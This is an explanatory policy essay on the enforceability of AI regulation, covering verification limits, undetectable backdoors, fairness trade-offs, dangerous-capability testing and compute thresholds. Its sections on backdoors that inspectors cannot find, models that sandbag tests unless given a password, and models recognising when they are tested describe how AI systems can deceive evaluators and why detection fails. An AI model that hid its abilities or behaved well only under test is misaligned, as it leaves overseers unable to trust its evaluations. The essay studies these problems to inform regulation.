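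Verification has since become an active field with an annual competition, which eight teams entered in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. But many of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on code that includes the rounding. They could handle single layers but solved under 10% of the problems involving whole networks.

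Proving things about language models is much harder. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof about a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The proof covers one behavior, closing quotation marks correctly, on a specified set of prompts. It applies to a replacement component that the researchers built, not to the mechanism the original model had learned. The researchers also found a prompt outside the set that made the component fail.

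Extending such proofs to dangerous behaviour would take more than faster computers. Katz and colleagues could express "the other aircraft is far away" as a range of numbers, but nobody has a formula for "this answer helps somebody build a weapon". A regulator could therefore reasonably require a formal proof for a small network that controls a machine, but requiring one for a chatbot would amount to a ban.

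### Backdoors that no inspector can find

A backdoor is a hidden way to make a model misbehave on command. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest contractor could keep a secret key that shows how to alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The contractor could then sell these alterations to applicants. The model would still perform well on all the bank's tests.

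Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any model and make it computationally infeasible for an inspector with black-box access but no key to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption online banking already relies on.

An inspector with white-box access and the training data may also be unable to tell whether a model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient method can detect one under certain simple training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer. They left open whether the result extends to other popular training methods. The proof also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding a tightly connected group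 hidden in a random network. Both proofs show that an inspector who could detect the backdoor could use the same method to forge a signature or solve one of these problems.

This is a problem for any rule that requires an inspector to certify that a model from an untrusted company contains no backdoor. It does not apply to accidental faults, and cruder backdoors are easier to deal with. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of training examples cannot have this kind of protection against a defender who has the weights and enough examples of the trigger. A regulator could also check the training process instead of the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove cryptographically that it had honestly followed a standard procedure, though producing the proof would take considerably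 more work than the training itself.

A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that, for some questions, the right answer for one input can be calculated from the right answers for others. For example, if the true answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A user who is suspicious of x can choose r at random, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first. Even if the contractor prepared x to trigger the backdoor, the user runs the model only on two random inputs, on which an otherwise accurate model is probably right.

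The defence needs only black-box access and works however cleverly the attacker built the model, because it depends on a pattern in the true answers. But many of the questions people ask a chatbot have no known pattern of this kind, so a regulator could require the method only for some narrow tasks.

### Fairness criteria that cannot all hold

The fairness theorems rest only on arithmetic and assume nothing about computers. Some American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Critics have proposed several tests of whether such software treats two groups equally. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the software cannot pass all of these tests if the groups reoffend at different rates.

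Suppose the tool flags some people as high-risk. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. Its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders it misses. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. It seems that each should be equal across groups.

Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, called the base rate. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate:

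FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups and p differs, FPR has to differ too, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and a tool with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
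| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A law-abiding member of group A is four times as likely to be on the high-risk list as a law-abiding member of group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. Suppose the scores are calibrated, meaning that in each group, 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The scores in a group then add up to the number of reoffenders, so the average score equals p, the share of the group that reoffends. Suppose also that in both groups the average score is x for people who do not reoffend and y for people who do. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y)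 = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too, unless the tool predicts perfectly, with x = 0 and y = 1.

No developer can comply with a rule that requires all of these equalities for groups with different base rates, but a rule that requires only some of them is workable. Suppose a legislature cares most about equal error rates, and a developer produces a tool with an FNR of 20 percent and an FPR of 10 percent in both groups. In group A, the tool correctly flags 400 people and wrongly flags 50, so 89 percent of its flags are right. In group B, it correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags 80, so only 67 percent are right. Some people will find this tool less fair than the first and others will find it fairer, and the theorem doesn't determine who is right.

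### What laws demand

Each of these theorems rules out a guarantee: an infallible verdict on every program, a certificate that an untrusted company's model has no backdoor, or equality on every measure of fairness at once. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly requires less. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act also calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and control attacks through training data or pre-trained components, but it does not require anyone to certify that a system has no backdoors.

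The Act also bans some uses of AI outright, including certain kinds of harmful manipulation. The authorities can enforce these bans without clearing every system in advance. Under Pérez-Acle's theorem, no method can confirm the compliance of every program that will never perform a forbidden action. But a record of what a program did can prove that it performed a forbidden action, and an authority that fines companies after a breach needs only that record.

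In 1978, US agencies issued hiring guidelines that used a single measure of fairness, the share of applicants selected from each group. The agencies treated a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. An employer could meet that standard without equalising any of Chouldechova's three quantities.

China came closer to requiring the impossible. Its 2023 draft rules on generative AI required the content to be "true and accurate", which no filter could guarantee for every statement. Under the final version, providers must instead take effective measures to improve accuracy. The rules still forbid AI services to generate several kinds of content, such as incitement to subvert state power, and set no permitted error rate. But a Chinese standards committee set one in its 2024 technical requirements, under which testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions and it passes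 if 90 percent of the answers are acceptable.

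## Can dangerous capabilities be measured well enough for a rule?

Under the Chinese standard, testers read a model's answers and count the unacceptable ones. Rules about catastrophic misuse depend on something harder to observe, such as whether a model would enable someone to build a biological weapon. Testers cannot let a person try to build one, so developers infer the danger from capability evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities, often dangerous ones. Critics say this inference is too unreliable to support a legal duty.

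EU law already relies on measuring dangerous capabilities. Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them to identify and mitigate "systemic risks", according to an analysis of the code of practice that spells out the duty by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission was to start enforcing it a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

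### From a threat to a trigger

Anthropic publishes a long account of its tests alongside each major model. It measures its models against thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and in the framework it uses to comply with the EU code and a California law on frontier AI.

The company first chooses a threat and describes a threshold in words. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, "CB-2", if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

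Another method is to test models on proxy tasks, which are safer than the real thing but require similar skills. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in 2026, Anthropic had experts in biology and chemistry work through weapon scenarios on paper with the model. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). An automated test compared the model's skill at designing RNA sequences with that of 57 human specialists. In another exercise, teams of biologists and AI experts had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease, and judges compared the generalists' plans with the specialists'.

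Testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Anthropic ran many of these tests on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The experts could also give it web search and research tools.

Finally, the company compares the results with the threshold, and because CB-2 has no pass mark, it has to weigh the evidence. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. In the crop exercise, the judges could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists'. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below CB-2, because it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

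### How hard the testers try

A model's score depends partly on how much time and help the testers give it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in mid-2026 that standard evaluations cap the computation an AI agent may use. Raising the cap changed how capable the agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

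A bigger budget can matter partly because it allows more attempts. Suppose a model solves a task in 5 percent of its attempts and can check whether each one worked, as a programmer can by running the code. The model has a 40 percent chance of solving the task within ten attempts and a 92 percent chance within fifty. A tester who allows only one attempt will report that the model nearly always fails.

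Poor tools can also lower a model's score. In a biology exercise involving Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, the teams reported significant operational problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage in which Anthropic attributes these problems more to its products and tools than to the model. The same model weights could therefore perform better with better software.

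Further training can also raise a score. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single correct answer to a test question. Scores sometimes rose even for models that had not been hiding any ability.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, suggests that Anthropic's RNA test may not have drawn out the model's full ability. The human specialists could spend two to three hours on the test. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which cost about $50 at the public version's price. By comparison, the review estimates that such specialists earn $150 to $250 an hour. It recommends giving the model more computation or showing how its score changes with the amount of computation.

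A regulator could require such a curve. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not reached the model's limit, and the regulator can treat the result as a minimum. A test before release can't include tools that users invent afterward, which is a reason to test the model again while it is in use.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem in testing personality, which nobody can observe directly. They say a test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the quality it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024.

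About 78 percent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of these definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a model's small lead was luck. The choice of questions can also mislead, because a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, for instance, tends to use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model may score well on it but still struggle with larger ones.

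Bean and colleagues reviewed many kinds of academic benchmarks. Their figures do not measure the quality of the tests that developers and governments design for weapons risks, though those tests need the same scrutiny.

Researchers can check part of a test's validity with statistics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions. When many models take several tests of the same skill, their scores should rise and fall together, and the pattern should also distinguish that skill from others. In the simplest form of this analysis, each test score is a hidden ability multiplied by some weight, plus an error peculiar to the test:

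score = weight × ability + error

The researcher estimates the weights from the correlations between tests. If a virology test correlates as strongly with general exam results as with other virology tests, it may be measuring little besides general ability. But several written tests can correlate perfectly with one another and still all be poor predictors of what happens in a laboratory.

### A trial in a real laboratory

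For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and let the other 77 also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

The participants worked for eight weeks in a real laboratory, without teachers or written protocols, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. A rule about help "beyond an internet search" would need an experiment much like this one.

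Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Leading models had already outscored experts on written biology benchmarks, so those benchmarks were a poor guide to how much the models would help a novice.

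The trial does not rule out that the models gave dangerous help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. The trial also left out some real difficulties, such as obtaining materials and joining the steps into one continuous process.

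The trial's main limitation now is its age. The participants finished in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic alone released at least four newer models. A regulator could not require a trial like this before every release, but occasional trials would show how far to trust the quicker tests that developers run for each release.

### Models that underperform on purpose

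A model might also hide its ability, which is called sandbagging. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that this could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions. Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute, staged a contest to see whether testers would notice.

A "red team" prepared five models. It trained two of them to sandbag, meaning to do worse than they could on certain tests, unless the prompt contained a password. The organisers could use the password to confirm that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious. A "blue team" then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training any of the models. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three of the other models, so it judged only one of the five correctly.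 With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it caught the sandbagger it had missed but still judged only two of the five correctly.

The methods failed in different ways:

| Method | Sandbagging models | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading answers and varying the prompts | Missed a model that imitated a weaker one | Odd habits caused false alarms |
| Probes that look for signs of deception in the network's activity | Gave a correct warning about one model on many tests | Double negatives caused false alarms |
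| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance every time | Scores sometimes rose as well |
| Training on other tests, or training the model not to refuse | Did not restore performance | Did not help to tell them from sandbaggers |

The third method matters most for regulation, because a regulator who wants to know what a model can do can simply record its score after training. An honest model's score may also rise, which could cause a false alarm for an investigator checking for sandbagging, but the higher score is still the better estimate of the model's ability. The tester needs permission to fine-tune the model, which outsiders with black-box access lack. She also needs a correct answer to train it on, which may not exist for a task that no human has ever done.

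Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms to pursue its own goal. But a model that planned its deception in writing might be easier to catch than the models tested. The experiment had one blue team and ten models, including five in a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often any method would fail.

A model has to recognise tests to sandbag only during them, and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

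A model's ability to detect tests is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of capability. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a behavioural test is useless. To defeat a capability test, the model must also underperform convincingly and keep doing so after testers have trained it on correct answers. Solving a hard new problem demonstrates capability whether or not the model detected the test.

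### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose testers try to get dangerous help from a model and never succeed. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the probability of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the testers cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be about 1 percent. Testers would need about three million attempts, all failed, to bring the limit down to one in a million.

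Ratings by human experts leave even more statistical uncertainty, because there are so few experts. No expert in Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1 rated the model as equal to a world-leading specialist, but the outside review noted that some of these evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Even if none of ten randomly chosen experts gave the top rating, as many as 26 percent of all such experts might have given it.

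The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent and typical of real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than 300 different questions. Malicious users are not typical, and they can keep trying. If 1 percent of attempts succeed, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 460 has a 99 percent chance. Attackers also learn from their failures and tell each other what works. A method that succeeds every time may be one that no tester thought of, and the 300 clean results would not rule it out.

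### Deciding without certainty

Drug regulators work within the same limits. Even a trial with thousands of patients can miss a rare side effect, so regulators approve drugs without certainty, collect reports of harm after the drugs go on sale, and withdraw some of them.

A rule on AI capabilities can likewise leave a safety margin by requiring protections before anybody is sure that a model is dangerous. Anthropic does this with its CB-1 threshold. It says it is difficult to know with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes the threshold, so it treats the model as though it does and applies filters, access controls and protections against theft of the weights. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also left a margin at the higher threshold, CB-2, by releasing that model with expanded biology safeguards even though it judged the model to be below the threshold.

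The burden of this margin falls largely on legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but biomedical organisations that need fewer restrictions must apply for access to Mythos.

The EU code deals with uncertainty by setting a standard of effort. Companies that sign its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company can meet this standard without proving that its model is safe, and the standard rises as testing improves. But two competent evaluators could still disagree about what should follow from the same results.

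Anthropic's recent decisions show how much the CB-2 threshold leaves to judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1, for Opus 5.5 in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November. In the exercise with Mythos 5.2, judges estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

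Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher scores would have changed its conclusion. He also expects someone to eventually find a way around the weaknesses that limit these models, causing a sudden jump in their capabilities. He was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

Safety margins and repeated tests only partly address this problem. A margin protects the public if it is larger than the jump in capability. Anthropic tests several versions of a model as it is trained, which could reveal a jump during training. If users discover a better technique after release, only later tests or reports of misuse would reveal the jump. By then the company may have to restrict a model that many people are using.

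Outside checks would make the judgement easier to trust. The review of Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about biology but found no sign that any third party had assessed it before the release. Outsiders do help assess AI research skills. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, without payment, using information from Anthropic and API access (sending requests to the model over the internet). It found that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

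A numerical threshold makes disagreements easier to see, but it does not end them. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous automation of research is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. METR put the speedup at about 1.9 times, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. When an estimate is this close, the result depends on whether the best guess must exceed 2 or a substantial chance of exceeding 2 is enough. A legislature could specify which standard applies before anyone runs the test.

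## Does training compute pick out the models a rule should cover?

A rule that makes developers test for dangerous abilities has to specify which models it covers. Lawmakers in the EU and the United States have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation ("compute") above which a legal duty applies. Expert reviews and laboratory trials for every model on Hugging Face would be too expensive, and a rule for dangerous models only would be circular, since developers would have to test a model to find out whether they had to test it.

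*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, explains the appeal of using training compute to decide which models a rule covers. Developers can estimate how much compute they will need before training starts, when there is no model to test, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* reports a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million to $10 million and one of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much.

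Some critics object that nobody can count compute reliably, and others that even an accurate count is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

### How to estimate training compute

For an ordinary language model, a simple formula gives the approximate compute, C:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. To predict one token, the computer does about two operations for each weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

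Here are two models of about the same size as ones Meta released in 2024:

| Weights | Training tokens | Compute | EU line of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Below |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Above |

The formula assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token, but many newer models don't. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. If each chip has a top speed of 300 trillion operations a second and achieves half of it, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

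### The thresholds and the paperwork

Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission also treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose.

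The revoked US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses 10^26. It includes compute used for later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

EU providers must estimate their compute before the main training run. If they expect to exceed the threshold, they must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they reached it. If they expect to stay below it, they must keep checking during training. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it cannot cite its safeguards as a reason to avoid classification. California does not require developers to file a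 compute estimate, so they work out for themselves whether the law covers them.

The EU allows estimates of training compute to be off by 30 percent in either direction. An estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP therefore leaves some doubt about whether a model is above the threshold. The estimates for both models in the table are outside that range.

### Can anyone count it reliably?

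Counting training compute is harder than the formula suggests, because developers do much more than one long training run. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether the total should include compute used for synthetic data (artificial training text), for training runs that crash and restart, and for techniques that turn out not to work. They think each question can be answered in many ways, and they worry that different states will choose different answers and that companies will exploit the differences.

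The European Commission has specified which compute counts toward a model's training total. If a developer has a model write 100 samples and keeps the best ten for training, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. Compute used for safety tests does not count, nor does compute used for failed experiments whose results the developer discards. California's definition covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have different totals under the EU and California rules.

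The Commission's exclusions include compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for exploratory research. This exclusion may become outdated, because the leading companies now use AI for a growing share of their research, and the Commission does not specify whether compute counts when an AI system runs the experiments and learns the lessons.

Whether developers report honestly is a separate problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regimes it examined rely on self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them or to detect undisclosed training runs.

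Outsiders can estimate training compute only roughly. The research institute Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, but rated its estimates as high-precision for only nine of them. When developers published too little, it often inferred compute from a model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the threshold.

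A regulator who can demand records can check a developer's figures more easily. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, suggests comparing the compute estimated from the model's size and the amount of training text with the compute estimated from the chips used and the hours they ran. A developer who understated the amount of text would then also have to falsify the hardware records to match. The study also suggests protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

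The Commission has had the legal power to investigate since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An honest developer can count compute well enough for most purposes, but nobody has yet shown that a regulator would catch a developer that misreports its compute.

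### Four ways to get more from less training

The second objection is harder to answer. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is unstable. As Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training*, she also objected that thresholds ignore how people use a model after its training ends. Ansari also describes four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, that can give a model advanced abilities while its training compute stays under the line. The EU guidelines deal with some of them:

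| Technique | How it works | Treatment in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A developer trains an existing model further | Another company normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute |
| Reusing a larger model's abilities | A small "student" model learns from a large "teacher" model, which is called distillation | The compute that trained the teacher does not count |
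| Model expansion | A developer enlarges a trained model and continues training, instead of starting from scratch | The compute behind the reused weights counts |
| Inference-time computation | The finished model reasons for longer or makes more attempts at a task | It does not count towards the training total |

Under the one-third rule, a company that fine-tuned the 405-billion-weight model would take on a provider's duties only if it used about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Training it on a billion tokens of specialist text would take about one five-thousandth of that compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly changed what a model could do using far less than a third of the original compute.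 The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third mark.

Distillation leaves another gap. Suppose the 405-billion-weight model writes a trillion tokens of the text used to train the 70-billion-weight one. Generating each token takes two operations per weight, so this adds about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model's total rises to 7.1 × 10^24, still below the threshold, although the larger model that served as its teacher is well above it. Harned points out that a company could do this with a teacher it never sells in the EU.

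Developers can also combine small models. Harned describes an experiment in which six openly available models built on one another's answers. Together they beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a benchmark of chatbot answers, although each had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Such a benchmark is weak evidence about dangerous skills, but any threshold applied to single models would miss this kind of improvement.

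### Computation after training

OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, with reinforcement learning to improve how it reasoned before answering. The model did better when it reasoned for longer, which takes more compute at inference, when the trained model is run. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. Epoch AI thinks both mini models were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which would put them below even the EU's threshold.

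Ansari suggests that a skill that takes 10^26 FLOP of training for a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 for one that can reason at length or make repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but AISI's finding that AI agents look more capable when testers let them use more compute points the same way.

A training threshold cannot include this computation, because users decide how much of it to use only after the model is finished. If the 70-billion-weight model writes a million tokens of reasoning about one problem, it uses only about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or one part in 45 million of its training compute. A regulator who added that to the training total could not expect it to push the model over the threshold.

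Compute can also mislead when a model has a narrow subject. ESM3, a model of proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the revoked US order's line for biological models but below the EU's line for systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still cover it, because the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

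### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these limits. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the most suitable measure for choosing which models deserve further scrutiny. Pistillo and colleagues similarly call a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". On this view, crossing the threshold is only a reason to examine a model more closely, for example with capability tests.

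Erben and colleagues call compute the best proxy available before a model's release, but report that its link to capability has weakened. These endorsements are not fully independent, since Lennart Heim co-wrote all three works.

Closer scrutiny can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, after some unnecessary tests and paperwork, but a dangerous model that the filter misses never gets that scrutiny. The four techniques and ESM3 all involve models that a filter would miss. The defence of the filter is therefore strongest where the regulator has another way to bring in models below the compute threshold, as the Commission does.

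### A line that stands still

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the 2025 proposal, had criticised thresholds a year earlier in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He wrote that banks generally still want to grow even though they face stricter rules as they do. Compute, however, is a cost, so companies want to cut it even without a law that rewards them for doing so. He cited a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year after its release with about one-eighteenth as many weights. He also predicted that a fixed threshold would cover more and more of the industry as chips improved.

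His argument about costs fits small models better than the largest ones. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The leading developers have apparently used their efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than to keep their models small. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU threshold.

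The prediction about coverage has held up well. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI placed 33 models above 10^25 that year and could not rule out another 22. Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model it estimated to be above 10^26. Extrapolating from trends at the time, it projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. The published count for 10^25 has not kept up with the models released since. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months.

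The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which has the law's text as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25. At fivefold growth a year, the leading models' compute rises tenfold in about 17 months, so a review that takes a year or two can be out of date by the time it ends.

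Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose, so a single threshold cannot both track the most advanced models and catch a specific dangerous ability. EU law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as those models grow. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But some dangers do not depend on a model's rank. A model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon remains just as dangerous after a better model appears. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a threshold meant to catch that ability would have to fall over time.

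### Regulating companies instead of models

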